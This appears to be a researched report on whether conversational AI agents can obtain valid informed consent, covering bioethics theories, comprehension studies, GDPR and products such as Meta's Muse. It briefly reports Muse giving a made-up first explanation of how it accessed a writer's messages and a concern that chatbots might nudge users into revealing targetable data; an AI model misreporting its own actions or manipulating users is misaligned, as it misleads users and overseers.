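# Can conversational AI agents obtain informed consent from their users?

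## Consent, and where conversational agents ask for it

Informed consent is permission given freely by someone who is able to make the decision and understands what they are permitting. Surgeons ask for it before they operate, and researchers before they enrol a volunteer. Companies need it before many uses of personal data, under privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Until recently, people asked for consent themselves, with the help of a paper form or a web page. Now some of the asking is done by conversational agents, which are software that talks with people in text or speech. Today these agents usually run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Some explain medical studies to possible volunteers. Others phone customers about new contract terms, or ask their own users for access to an email account or a means of payment.

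### The parts of informed consent

The modern idea of informed consent comes from research ethics. In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg, trying German doctors who had experimented on concentration-camp prisoners, set out ten rules for research on human beings, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first rule makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and requires that the subject know and understand enough to decide. The World Medical Association applied the principle to medical research generally in its Declaration of Helsinki, adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024. Under the declaration, whoever seeks consent must first make sure that the person has understood the information.

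Ethicists usually divide informed consent into five parts: capacity, disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness and decision. Suppose a hospital invites a woman to join a trial that compares two blood-pressure drugs. Capacity is her ability to take in the facts, weigh them and reach a choice. Someone confused by a high fever may lack it for a few days. Disclosure means the hospital tells her the trial's purpose, its risks, her alternatives and that she may leave. Comprehension means she understands those facts correctly. Even an accurate leaflet can leave her thinking that her doctor will pick the better drug for her, when a computer assigns the drugs at random. Voluntariness means nobody threatens her or hints that her care will suffer if she declines. The decision is a definite act by which she says yes or no.

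Any one of the five can be missing when the other four are present. Ethicists and lawyers disagree about how much of the information she has to understand, but very few of them would accept her signature alone as enough.

Clicking "I agree" supplies a decision but little else that informed consent requires. The website records when the person clicked, and a link to the terms provides some disclosure. Nobody checks whether the person is a child or has read any of the terms, and refusing normally means going without the service. *Consent Understanding and Verification for Personalized Assistive Systems*, by Jaggi, Carli and colleagues, makes a similar criticism of digital consent in health care, that long, fixed texts overload people, who then agree to things they have not understood, such as the sharing of their medical data with third parties. A court may still hold the person to the contract,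 but informed consent is a stricter standard.

Clinical research often misses that standard too. Jaggi and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, report that nearly 45% of participants in clinical studies cannot name a single risk of the study they have joined. But such a figure is considered a failure in research ethics, and researchers have measured it, while hardly any website operator has a comparable number for its own terms.

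### Data terms and model terms

An agent's provider is the company or institution that runs it and whose terms the user accepts. Those terms cover two different things.

Data terms set out how long the provider stores what the user says or shares, whether it trains models on it, who may read it, who else receives it, and how the user can have it deleted. Smith (2025) describes human review, drawing on Business Insider's interviews with four contract workers who reviewed people's chats with Meta's AI to help improve it. The workers said that users shared real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that unredacted personal data appeared more often in Meta's projects than in similar work for other clients. Storage is another data term that people rarely think about. According to a University of Sydney article (2025), the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler found that Meta's AI app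 "kept a copy of everything" by default, and that clearing its memory took some effort. Meta responded that the app gives users transparency and control.

Model terms are what the user should know about the system: it is a machine, it can be wrong, its provider can change it, and it may act on the user's behalf. For example, a person who asks an assistant to book a hotel for a weekend should know that it may book the wrong night, and that the hotel will treat the booking as the person's own.

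It helps to separate data terms from model terms because they go wrong in different places. A breach of the data terms happens out of the user's sight, on a server or a contractor's screen. The model terms apply to the conversation itself, including the request for consent, where the agent can be wrong about its own terms just as it can be wrong about a hotel.

### Asking for oneself and asking for someone else

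An agent can ask for consent in two roles. In one, it asks on behalf of its own provider, which benefits when the user agrees. The provider may get more training data, or a customer who spends more through the service. Fortune (2025) asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about this when Meta was starting to use chatbot conversations to target advertisements. Bender worried that the chatbot might begin nudging people to reveal things that make them easier to target. Bender was predicting this from the company's incentives and did not claim to have seen a chatbot do it. The company does have that incentive, though, and it also writes the agent's instructions.

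In the other role, the agent explains a request from someone else, such as a hospital seeking volunteers for a study. This can reduce the conflict of interest, because the firm that supplies the software may have no stake in the patient's decision. But hospitals and drug companies want to fill their studies, and a software firm paid for each volunteer would have as much stake in the answer as a provider asking for itself.

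An agent can also play both roles in one conversation. Before a hospital's chatbot explains the blood-pressure trial, it has to ask the woman to accept its own data terms, because she is about to type her medical history into it. She could sensibly agree to either the data terms or the trial without agreeing to the other.

### Agents that already ask

Voice assistants have accepted spoken permission for years. Amazon lets developers of Alexa skills (add-on programs) have the assistant ask customers aloud for things like their name or permission to set reminders, and customers can approve by speaking. The request has to fit into a sentence or two, which limits how much customers can learn from it.

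Software can now handle the whole process of collecting acceptance by telephone. CloudTalk's *Capture Verbal Consent for Updated Terms at Scale* advertises an agent that calls a company's customers, tells them the terms and conditions have changed, gives a short summary and asks whether they accept. If the customer says yes, the agent logs the time and files the acknowledgment for later audits. If the customer hesitates, it offers to send a written summary, and if the customer objects, it passes the call to staff. The sample instructions forbid the agent to interpret legal language, answer legal questions or say "you must agree". But they have it call the change a "required update", which many customers will take to mean that they must agree. The script does not check whether the customer has understood the summary. Of the five parts of informed consent, the product obtains a decision and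 gives a brief disclosure.

Medicine is moving more cautiously. *Large Language Models in Informed Consent* (Bierer, Baker and colleagues, 2026) sorts the uses of language models around consent into seven groups. Five concern the paperwork: plainer wording, glossaries, pictures, translation and accessible formatting. The other two are chatbots that talk people through a consent form and tools that test comprehension, including by teach-back, in which the person explains the matter back and the explainer corrects any mistakes. The review lists invented facts, omissions and demographic bias as the main ways these tools fail.

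Until recently, there was little evidence about using AI to obtain consent to treatment, as distinct from consent to research. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* (Goldschmitt, Gleim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature from 2012 to June 2024 and included 27 studies. Only eight involved AI, either to answer patients' questions or to draft documents, which suggests that few people had tried it. The review concluded that digital tools can improve patients' understanding, but that AI did not yet seem fit for use without medical oversight. The conclusion about AI is weak evidence of what current models can explain, because they are far more capable than the systems reviewed, which date from mid-2024 or earlier.

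Jaggi and colleagues built the most thorough of these designs, a health assistant that asks people to consent to its own handling of their data. It presents the consent form in sections, each with a short explanation and examples, and the user accepts or rejects each one before opening an account. A wrong answer to a question about the terms sends the user back to review them. Weeks later, the assistant can ask again, using true-or-false questions, questions with numerical answers (such as how long data is stored) and questions that users answer in their own words. Refusing any section ends the service, so, as with an "I agree" button, someone who dislikes one clause must accept it or give up the assistant. The paper describes a design and gives no results from users, so it shows that a developer can build such a process but leaves open whether it improves people's understanding.

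The stakes of consent are highest with personal agents, because users who agree give them the means to act. OpenAI's Dots, which work inside ChatGPT, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to them. In December 2026, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan, and to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Google made a similar move a year earlier. According to PolitiFact, its Gemini Deep Research tool can draw on a user's Gmail, Drive and Chat once the user has given permission.

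Meta's Muse, launched in the United States in September 2026, is the best documented of the group. It runs in a chat window and can connect to email, calendars, payments and shopping. Users choose which services it may reach, according to Lacsina's *Meta's new AI can read your emails, spend your money* (2026). Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that when Muse proposes an action, a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Users can let Muse read without letting it write, and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Meta's executives told Axios that they did not want a prompt for every small step, since people who see too many prompts approve them by reflex. Muse therefore asks about more sensitive actions and carries out low-risk ones that the user has already authorised.

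This gives users much finer control over the agent's actions than a single "I agree" would. Meta's data terms, however, let it use the queries people send to its models by default, and users who object have to find the setting that turns this off. Meta says it keeps what Muse stores in its private workspace separate from its advertising systems. But Time's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), drawing on internal instructions, found that Muse maps its users and their contacts, including people who do not use it. The non-users have not consented, and a user who connects an address book may not realize that doing so brings them in.

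A dispute in September 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell afterwards whether a user consented, and to what. Jason Aten, a columnist at the magazine Inc., received a notification from Muse suggesting that a conversation he was having with his podcast co-host would make a good column. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*, Aten wrote that he had never let Muse read his messages and remembered choosing not to. Meta denied that Muse had read them without consent. Muse's own first explanation was made up. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026), a Mac software developer, tested whether code could open the Mac's message database. The operating system refused unless the user had switched on a setting called Full Disk Access, and going through another program triggered a visible warning. Reece was fairly confident after the test that Muse does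 not read messages without permission, but thought it very hard to reconstruct what had gone wrong on Aten's computer.

If Reece is right, Aten may have granted access at some point through a setting whose name does not mention messages, though nobody has confirmed this. Meta would then have had his permission, but Aten would not have known what he had permitted. A log could show that he turned the setting on, but not what he thought it did. Similarly, CloudTalk's time stamp cannot show that a customer understood what had changed in the contract well enough to explain it to a friend.

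So what would an agent have to do in the conversation for a user's yes to count as informed consent? And what evidence would it need afterwards to prove to someone with no stake in the answer that it had done so?

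## How much a person must understand, and whether a machine may take consent

Later codes of research ethics followed the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki in tying consent to understanding. The Belmont Report, which an American national commission published in 1978, makes investigators responsible for finding out whether a subject has understood. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences lists 26 items that a researcher must cover with every volunteer, and expects the researcher to make sure the volunteer has adequately understood them. In *Informed Consent*, Millum and Bromwich call it the standard view that consent is valid only if the volunteer understands everything the researcher has to disclose.

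Read charitably, "adequately" requires only a rough grasp of, say, the most common and most serious harms, since nobody could expect a volunteer to recite the exact probability of every side effect. Even so, under the standard view an agent would have to get every item of its terms across to the user before it could accept the user's agreement.

### Consent as autonomous authorisation

The best-known defence of a demanding standard is Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). Faden and Beauchamp distinguished two senses of "informed consent". In the first, a person autonomously authorises someone to do something, which means acting intentionally, with substantial understanding, and largely free of other people's control. In the second, consent is whatever satisfies the rules of an institution or legal system, such as a signature on the right form.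 Either can occur without the other. A thoughtful fifteen-year-old may fully understand an operation and authorise it even though the law requires a parent's signature. An adult who signs a hospital's form without reading it meets the hospital's rules but lacks the understanding that autonomous authorisation requires. Faden and Beauchamp wanted institutions to judge their rules by how well those rules secure autonomous authorisation.

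On Millum and Bromwich's reading of the book, a person must understand roughly the facts that would matter to their own decision. They argue against this view with two cases involving a drug with several risks. In the first, the researcher knows of risks A and B, describes both, and adds that there may be others nobody knows about. The volunteer understands all of this and agrees. In the second, the researcher also knows about risk C but gives the same explanation without mentioning it. The volunteer's understanding is identical in the two cases, yet his consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second. The difference is the researcher's silence about risk C, which a theory based only on the volunteer's understanding cannot take into account.

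A defender could amend the theory so that the volunteer must understand everything relevant that the researcher knows. Millum and Bromwich reply that the amended theory gives the right verdict but no longer explains why it is right. If understanding matters because it helps people protect their interests, the facts that one researcher happens to know have no special importance.

This is a good argument that the duty to disclose does not rest entirely on the need for understanding. It is a weaker objection to the idea that consent needs understanding, because Faden and Beauchamp also require freedom from control, and a researcher who hides a known risk is controlling the decision.

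### What people in clinical trials understand

A bigger difficulty for the demanding standard is that many people fail it. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, searched for every study up to October 2013 that had measured what people in clinical trials, or the parents of children in them, understood about their consent. They excluded studies that tested ways of improving understanding or involved patients with cognitive deficits. The resulting 103 studies covered 135 cohorts of 8 to 1,789 people. A third of the cohorts came from cancer trials, and about four fifths came from middle- or high-income countries. The researchers pooled the results for thirteen things a participant might be expected to understand.

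| What the participant understood | Pooled share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| Nature of the study (that it was research) | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Voluntary nature of participation | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| Potential risks and side-effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
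| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
| Availability of other treatment after withdrawing | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
| That the trial compared treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
| That benefit was uncertain (no therapeutic misconception) | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2 |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| Placebo (a dummy treatment) | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomisation (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

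A quarter of participants did not know that they could leave the study, and nearly half did not know that their treatment had been assigned at random. The therapeutic misconception in the table means mistaking research for personal care. Millum and Bromwich cite an American survey of cancer patients in trials. In that survey, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure.

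Each percentage covers a single item, so the share of people who understood everything must be lower than most of these figures. An earlier review, which covered surgery as well as trials, put that share at about half.

The pooled figures are rough because results differed widely between studies, and only 79 of the 135 data sets recorded whether the interviewers worked on the trial. Participants may well have understood less than the table suggests, because they did worse on several items when they had to answer in their own words than when they could choose from a list. People with less schooling were less likely to understand randomisation, placebo or the freedom to withdraw. Participants in low-income countries were less likely to understand that taking part was voluntary, and Tam and colleagues suggest that some may not dare to refuse a doctor.

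Understanding of these items had not improved in 30 years, or after the World Health Organization issued its guidelines for good clinical practice. Tam and colleagues offer four possible explanations: understanding is already as high as it can get, trials have become harder to explain, researchers have not tried hard enough, or the analysis lacked the statistical power to detect a gain. The first seems the least likely, because another meta-analysis they cite found that better forms and longer discussions raise understanding.

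A later review, *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), found no better results. The review covered only studies that had published their questionnaires, 14 in all. The share of participants who understood randomisation ranged from 10% to 96% across studies, and in most of the studies few people answered correctly. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska expect patients in ordinary medical care to understand no more than trial participants do, since doctors probably explain a trial more thoroughly than a routine treatment.

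Setting a standard for how much a conversational agent's users must understand when they consent poses a dilemma. If consent is valid only when people understand everything disclosed to them, much of medical research has enrolled people without valid consent and ought to stop, a conclusion hardly anyone in research ethics draws. But if consent can be valid with much less understanding, a company may argue that a shortened version of its terms page is enough.

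Some experts who set a standard of understanding are reluctant to enforce it. Beskow and Weinfurt (2019), in *Exploring Understanding of "Understanding"*, had earlier convened a panel to agree on the facts a person must understand before giving samples to a biobank, a store of tissue and data for future research. They then showed the panel evidence that about a third of potential participants would not grasp all of these facts, even after reviewing them and retaking the test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to turn away people who did not understand them. Beskow and Weinfurt suggested that understanding might be better seen as an aspiration than a requirement.

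### Accounts that ask for less

That suggestion has a precedent in philosophy. In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, which restates a case first made in the *Lancet* in 2003, Sreenivasan (2007) argues that the standard view, that valid consent requires comprehension, mistakes an ethical aspiration for a minimum standard, makes the investigator solely responsible for understanding, and would shut down many otherwise ethical studies. Sreenivasan reasons that a requirement that would end so much valuable research needs a strong justification, and the obvious one is that understanding lets people protect their own interests. But some trials that an ethics committee has reviewed are good for the participant anyway, because the direct medical benefit alone makes their risks worth running. In those trials, Sreenivasan concludes, a competent adult who has received the information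 and agrees freely gives valid consent even if she has misunderstood the balance of risk and benefit.

Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, objects that hardly any trials fit Sreenivasan's description. Even a trial that compares two standard drugs usually adds blood draws, scans or biopsies that the patient does not need, so taking part is riskier than ordinary care. The few exceptions, such as some studies of how to improve a clinic's routine, do aim at the patient's good, so a patient who believes this is not mistaken. Sreenivasan also suggested treating uninformed consent like uninformed refusal, which everyone accepts as valid. Bromwich replies that a woman who refuses a procedure out of ignorance may lose a benefit, but if she agrees out of ignorance and the surgeon goes ahead, the surgeon has touched her without permission.

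Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill took a different approach in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), starting from what consent does. Surgeons have a duty not to cut people open, and a patient's consent waives that duty for one operation. On this view, consent needs good communication about the waiver, in true and relevant words that the listener can follow and question. It does not need ever more information, which would be a hopeless aim because there is always more to tell about any operation. *Advance research directives* describes a similar account of consent as a speech act, and adds that a waiver also affects third parties, since a bystander who would otherwise have to stop the surgeon no longer has to.

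Manson and O'Neill's account has trouble with a listener who misunderstands the waiver after a faultless explanation. If good communication depends only on the speaker's conduct, a person can give up a right without knowing it, and it is odd to call that a waiver. If it also depends on the listener's understanding, the person must understand at least what they are waiving, and someone has to find out whether they do.

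Millum and Bromwich state that last requirement explicitly and keep it minimal. On their account, disclosure and understanding serve different purposes. Disclosure prevents one person from controlling another's decision by managing the information he receives. A researcher must therefore tell a volunteer, in a form he can follow, anything she knows that she has reason to think is relevant and judges he would expect to hear. If she knows he speaks only Spanish, reading him the risks in English would control his decision as surely as not telling him.

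Without some understanding, saying yes is not consent. Suppose a doctor asks to draw a patient's blood, and the patient mishears, thinks she is asking about the traffic, and says yes. He has not consented to anything. A person must understand that someone is asking for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be permitting. This minimum does not include the risks or purposes, because someone can knowingly agree to an injection without knowing its risks, but not without knowing that it is an injection. If this is right, many of the people who did badly in Tam and colleagues' figures still gave valid consent.

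This is hard to accept in serious cases, including one that Millum and Bromwich themselves describe. Billy is deciding whether to join an early trial of a device that surgeons implant in the brain. The doctor explains everything clearly, but Billy stares out of the window and grasps little except that surgeons will open his skull. Millum and Bromwich agree that it seems wrong to enrol him. Their explanation is that researchers have a duty, separate from obtaining valid consent, to help people decide well, and that this duty is stronger when the stakes are higher.

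The reply works for doctors, who owe their patients care. It works less well for a software company, which has no comparable duty to help its users decide well, so only the minimum applies. But Millum and Bromwich also hold that a researcher who keeps using a method of explanation known to fail, when a better one is available, risks exerting the kind of control that invalidates consent. Companies know that almost nobody reads their terms. A company that already runs an agent able to explain those terms in conversation has a better method, and less excuse for relying on a link to them.

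### Three users

Suppose a company's budgeting assistant asks three people to accept its data terms. The company stores their chats, lets contractors read some of them, and erases deleted chats after ninety days. Maya can explain all of this correctly. Daniel agrees, but he thinks deleted chats are erased immediately. Ruth cuts the explanation short, types "I trust you", and accepts.

Maya's consent is valid on every account, as long as nobody has pressed her into it.

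Daniel's case is harder. For Faden and Beauchamp, it depends on whether the ninety days would have mattered to him. If they would, he has followed the company's procedure without autonomously authorising the storage. For Manson and O'Neill, it depends on how he came by his mistake. If the agent told him only that he could "delete chats at any time", it communicated badly, but if it stated the ninety days plainly and invited questions, it did its part. Sreenivasan's argument gives the company little support because it covers only arrangements that serve the person's interests anyway, and keeping deleted chats mostly serves the company. Millum and Bromwich's account is the most permissive, yet it is the least favourable to the company here. On their view, a person must understand what the company is asking permission to do, which includes keeping chats after their owner has deleted them. Daniel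 has permitted storage only until deletion. His consent would stand if he had only underestimated the chance of a data breach.

Ruth may know only that there are some terms. For Faden and Beauchamp, she has not authorised the storage, though she may have authorised the company to decide for her if she understood that she was doing so. Manson and O'Neill would be more sympathetic, because people reasonably rely on others all the time, but they would ask what grounds she had for trusting this company. Sreenivasan could say that the company need not bear full responsibility for her ignorance. Millum and Bromwich could accept her consent even if she skipped the risks and the reasons, but she would still have to know what she was permitting, because someone who does not know that strangers may read her chats has not agreed to it. Telling her this in one sentence before she accepted would probably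 be enough.

All of this suggests that a user must at least know that the agent is making a request, that they can refuse, and what the provider or the agent will be allowed to do. Even under the lenient accounts of what must be understood, a user who does not know these things has not consented. The case for requiring more understanding grows with what the user could lose, so it is stronger for an agent with access to a bank account than for one that stores recipes.

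### What data protection law asks

The GDPR sets a different standard. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, the company that decides how the data is used must be able to demonstrate that the person consented. If it asks for consent in a written document that also covers other matters, the request must stand out, in an intelligible and easily accessible form and in plain language. People may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Whether the consent was free depends partly on whether the company made its service conditional on consent to the use of data it did not need.

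Neither article requires a company to check that a particular person has understood. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued guidelines on consent in 2020. Under these, a company must at least tell people who it is, the purpose of each use of their data, what kind of data it will collect and that they can withdraw consent, and the message should be easy for the average person to understand. Older guidance on transparency, which the Board endorsed, suggests testing a text on a panel of users if a company is unsure whether people can follow it.

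Proving consent is harder than many companies assume. In 2020 the European Court of Justice ruled on Orange Romania, a telephone company that kept copies of customers' identity papers. Its contracts stated that the customer had been informed and had agreed, but sales staff had sometimes ticked the box themselves. The court held that such a clause did not by itself prove consent. The company had to show that the customer had actively agreed after receiving information that made the consequences easy to understand. The court also objected to contract terms that could mislead customers into thinking they had to agree. A telephone script announcing a "required update" could mislead them in the same way.

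So the law requires the company to give people a fair chance to understand, and to prove that it did. Daniel's consent would probably be lawful if the notice clearly stated the ninety days. Ruth's might be too, since the company must inform her but she has no duty to listen. As proof, the Board suggests keeping a record of the session and a copy of what the person saw. A chat transcript does this well, but it may also be evidence against the company. If Daniel asked whether deleting a chat removed it at once and the agent said yes, the transcript would show that the company had misinformed him.

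Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would make it easier for companies to develop and run AI on personal data without asking for consent, by relying on their "legitimate interests" instead. It would not change the definition of consent.

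American medical law similarly emphasizes disclosure. Gutmann Koch (2024) argues that it should change to also require doctors to make sure patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives.

### Whether a machine may take consent

When Ruth typed "I trust you", she may have meant the assistant or the company behind it, but only the company can be held to a promise. Consent changes what the surgeon or the provider may do, and whoever passes the question and answer between them and the person consenting is a messenger. A paper form already does some of this. A conversational agent does more, because it chooses the words, answers questions and may judge whether the person is ready to decide.

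In *Consent-GPT* (2023), Allen, Earp and colleagues considered having a language model obtain consent before surgery. In their example, Jane, who wants a tubal ligation (an operation to prevent pregnancy permanently), talks to an app in the weeks before the operation. Her surgeon receives a transcript and briefly confirms her consent on the day. They compare the app with the junior doctors who often obtain consent now. In a survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. In a survey of surgical interns in Ireland, 73.3% had never been supervised while obtaining consent. Doctors also often seek consent on the morning of the operation. Allen and colleagues conclude that wherever hospitals may delegate consent to a junior doctor, a good language model would probably do it better, and that doctors might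 be obliged to use one if evidence bears this out.

The comparison with a junior doctor is fair, but junior doctors' usual practice is a low standard. Allen and colleagues note that a junior doctor typically checks understanding only by asking whether the patient has understood, and they propose the same for the app. An app could match the junior doctor and still leave the patient no nearer to the standard in Tam and colleagues' table. In Allen and colleagues' simulated conversation, the app also leaves pain after the operation out of its opening list of risks, and mentions it only when Jane complains that nobody told her.

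Of the objections, better models are most likely to weaken the one about accuracy, but the problem remains, as Muse showed when it invented an explanation of how it had obtained a columnist's messages. Accountability is a separate problem. A junior doctor who is asked to work beyond his competence has a duty to say so and answers for it if he does not. Allen and colleagues accept that a language model cannot bear responsibility in this way, and leave it with the treating doctor, with some liability for the developer. Not every legal system would allow even that much delegation. In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania found that a neurosurgeon had not obtained valid consent because he had left part of the explanation to his physician assistant. A court that takes this view is unlikely to let a doctor delegate the explanation to an app.

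In research, ethics boards approve consent documents word by word before a study begins, but they cannot approve in advance a reply that a model composes on the spot. In *Augmenting research consent*, Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) propose that boards approve a base script and then audit a random sample of transcripts, while researchers remain fully accountable for what the model tells people. They also suggest no-fault compensation for volunteers whom the model has misled. They prefer a hybrid in which a researcher first meets the volunteer, who then chooses a conventional consent process, the model, or both. The model reports signs of confusion to the researcher, and the volunteer can ask to speak to a person afterwards. However, checking every conversation would use up much of the time that the model was supposed to save.

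For *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) asked 376 people in Britain whether a patient's consent to a gallbladder operation was valid. All of them read the same conversation explaining the operation to the patient, Robin, but some were told that Robin had talked to the surgeon, others to a junior doctor, and others to an AI app. The share who strongly agreed that the consent was valid was 86.3% for the surgeon, 88.6% for the junior doctor and 62.8% for the app. Satisfaction differed more, with 88.7% strongly satisfied with the surgeon and 45.5% with the app. The app was rated lower even though Robin had two weeks to use it and only ten minutes with either doctor, on the morning of the operation.

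The result is fairly clear evidence about trust, but it does not show that the app informs people less well, since the words were identical. If anything, it is a reason for caution about using public opinion to set the standard, because whether people judged consent valid depended on who was talking, even though Robin's knowledge was held constant. The experiment also had a surgeon in charge throughout, so it does not show how people would judge a chatbot that asks for consent on its own company's behalf.

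Critics also worry about the loss of human contact. A researcher across a table can see a volunteer hesitate or glance at her husband before answering, but a text chat shows none of this. In the simulated conversation, Jane does tell the app that she is unsure about the operation but does not want to upset her partner. The app replies that the decision is hers and suggests talking to her doctor or a counsellor. A good doctor might have stopped there and asked to see her alone. Allen and colleagues doubt that software that reads facial expressions would fully solve the problem, and want to keep some human involvement. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, a review, describes a small trial of GPT-4 for surgical consent in which 71% of participants felt sufficiently informed but only 57% felt respected. The objection has less force for data terms, where the agent replaces a checkbox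 rather than a human conversation.

Conflicts of interest, by contrast, are worse with the provider's own agent. A drug company could instruct a model to nudge people into a trial, so the legal scholar Jennifer Bard has called for a ban on persuasive AI in trial consent. Allen and colleagues reply that human researchers also persuade, that nobody records them, and that a model should be neither more nor less persuasive than a person would be. Transcripts would let researchers check this. But Allen and colleagues admit that it is hard to say where persuasion becomes coercion, and that enrolment rates would not show whether a model had coerced people, since easier access to the study would also raise them.

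Their answer assumes that someone other than the model's owner reads the transcripts. In a hospital, the surgeon reviews the conversation, and in a trial, the ethics board can audit it. When a provider's agent asks a user to accept the provider's own terms, the company that benefits from the user's agreement also keeps the only record. This objection is to the company's position, so it would also apply to a human employee working from the same script. An outside check on what users understood would partly address it.

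## Choosing the data and model terms a user must grasp

Before anyone can check whether users understood an agent's terms, someone has to decide which facts they needed to understand. Pointing to the full text does not answer this, because hardly anyone reads it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 American students to join a fictitious social network, NameDrop. Three quarters chose a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, where the researchers had planted clauses about passing data to employers and the US National Security Agency, and about giving up a first-born child as payment. About 98% missed these clauses, and 93% accepted the terms.

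People who skip the terms still bring beliefs about them from elsewhere. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that many users poorly understand what language models store and can infer. Users may also assume that a chat about their mental health has the same legal protection as a talk with a therapist. An agent therefore has to correct wrong beliefs as well as fill gaps in knowledge, because an accurate sentence about "processing user content" will not stop someone from thinking of the assistant as a confidant.

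### How much to leave out

The obvious remedy is a shorter text. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) tested how short it should be. They started from the consent form for a stroke-prevention drug trial that Bristol Myers Squibb had run in 30 countries. They recruited 334 healthy American adults from a survey panel, oversampling people with little schooling or from ethnic minorities, and asked them to imagine they were patients considering the trial. Each participant read one of three randomly assigned forms online. Participants could not turn back a page, a timer on each page discouraged skimming, and they had to answer the 14 comprehension questions from memory.

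| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Estimated reading time | 31½ min | 17½ min | 6 min |
| Average comprehension score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Knew the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
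| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The medium form did significantly better than both of the others, while the small gap between the long and short forms could easily be due to chance. To make the medium form, Emanuel and colleagues removed repetition, shortened sentences, put the risks in tables and added timelines of clinic visits. The short form, adapted from a summary template that the US Food and Drug Administration drafted in 2024, was just as easy to read, so difficult wording cannot explain why its readers scored ten points lower. This may be partly because the short form left things out. Some questions concerned details such as the tests involved and the length of the study, and 14.5% of the short form's readers wanted more information about procedures, compared with 2.9% of the long form's.

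The bottom row of the table shows felt understanding, a person's own belief that they have understood. It was about 95% overall and hardly varied, although readers of the long form got a third of the answers wrong. A provider that tested three versions of its terms by asking "Was this clear?" would have rated all three about equally good.

The experiment has limits. The participants were not patients, nobody discussed the form with them, and a good conversation might have closed the gaps between the forms. The medium form did not improve comprehension among less-educated and minority participants, whom plain wording is often meant to help, though it did no harm. Emanuel and colleagues also did not register their analysis in advance.

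Few people will spend 17 minutes on the terms of a budgeting app, so an agent should follow the medium form's editing, not its length. The researchers cut legal language and repetition before they cut facts, and the version they cut further lost most of the gain. They also note that when a short summary accompanies a full consent form, people routinely ignore the full form. A provider should therefore assume that most users will never see what its agent leaves out, even if the agent links to the complete policy.

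### What the terms of leading assistants allow

The current terms of two leading assistants, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, offer examples of what a user might need to understand. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 4 June, lets the company train its models on users' content unless they opt out. This content includes prompts, uploaded files, voice recordings and data from connected services. OpenAI's legal basis for training is "legitimate interests" rather than consent. So a European who leaves the training setting unchanged has not consented to training in the GDPR's sense, and an agent that said "by continuing, you agree to training" would misdescribe OpenAI's terms.

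Until Anthropic changed it in 2025, the company's *Privacy Policy* ruled out training on chats unless the user had opted in or reported the material, or a chat had been flagged for safety review. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), the company may now use consumers' chats and coding sessions "if you choose to allow us to". The clause, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, permits training "unless you opt out". The first phrase suggests that training is off until the user acts, and the second that it is on. Anthropic (2025) told existing users that they had to make a selection to keep using Claude after 8 October 2025, so either phrase is defensible for them. But users need to know whether training is on in their own account now, and an agent that can read the account's settings can tell them.

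Even after users opt out of training, Anthropic still uses chats flagged for safety review and material they send as feedback. OpenAI also trains on content from users who give feedback. Someone who has opted out may not expect that giving a bad answer a thumbs-down can let the company use that chat.

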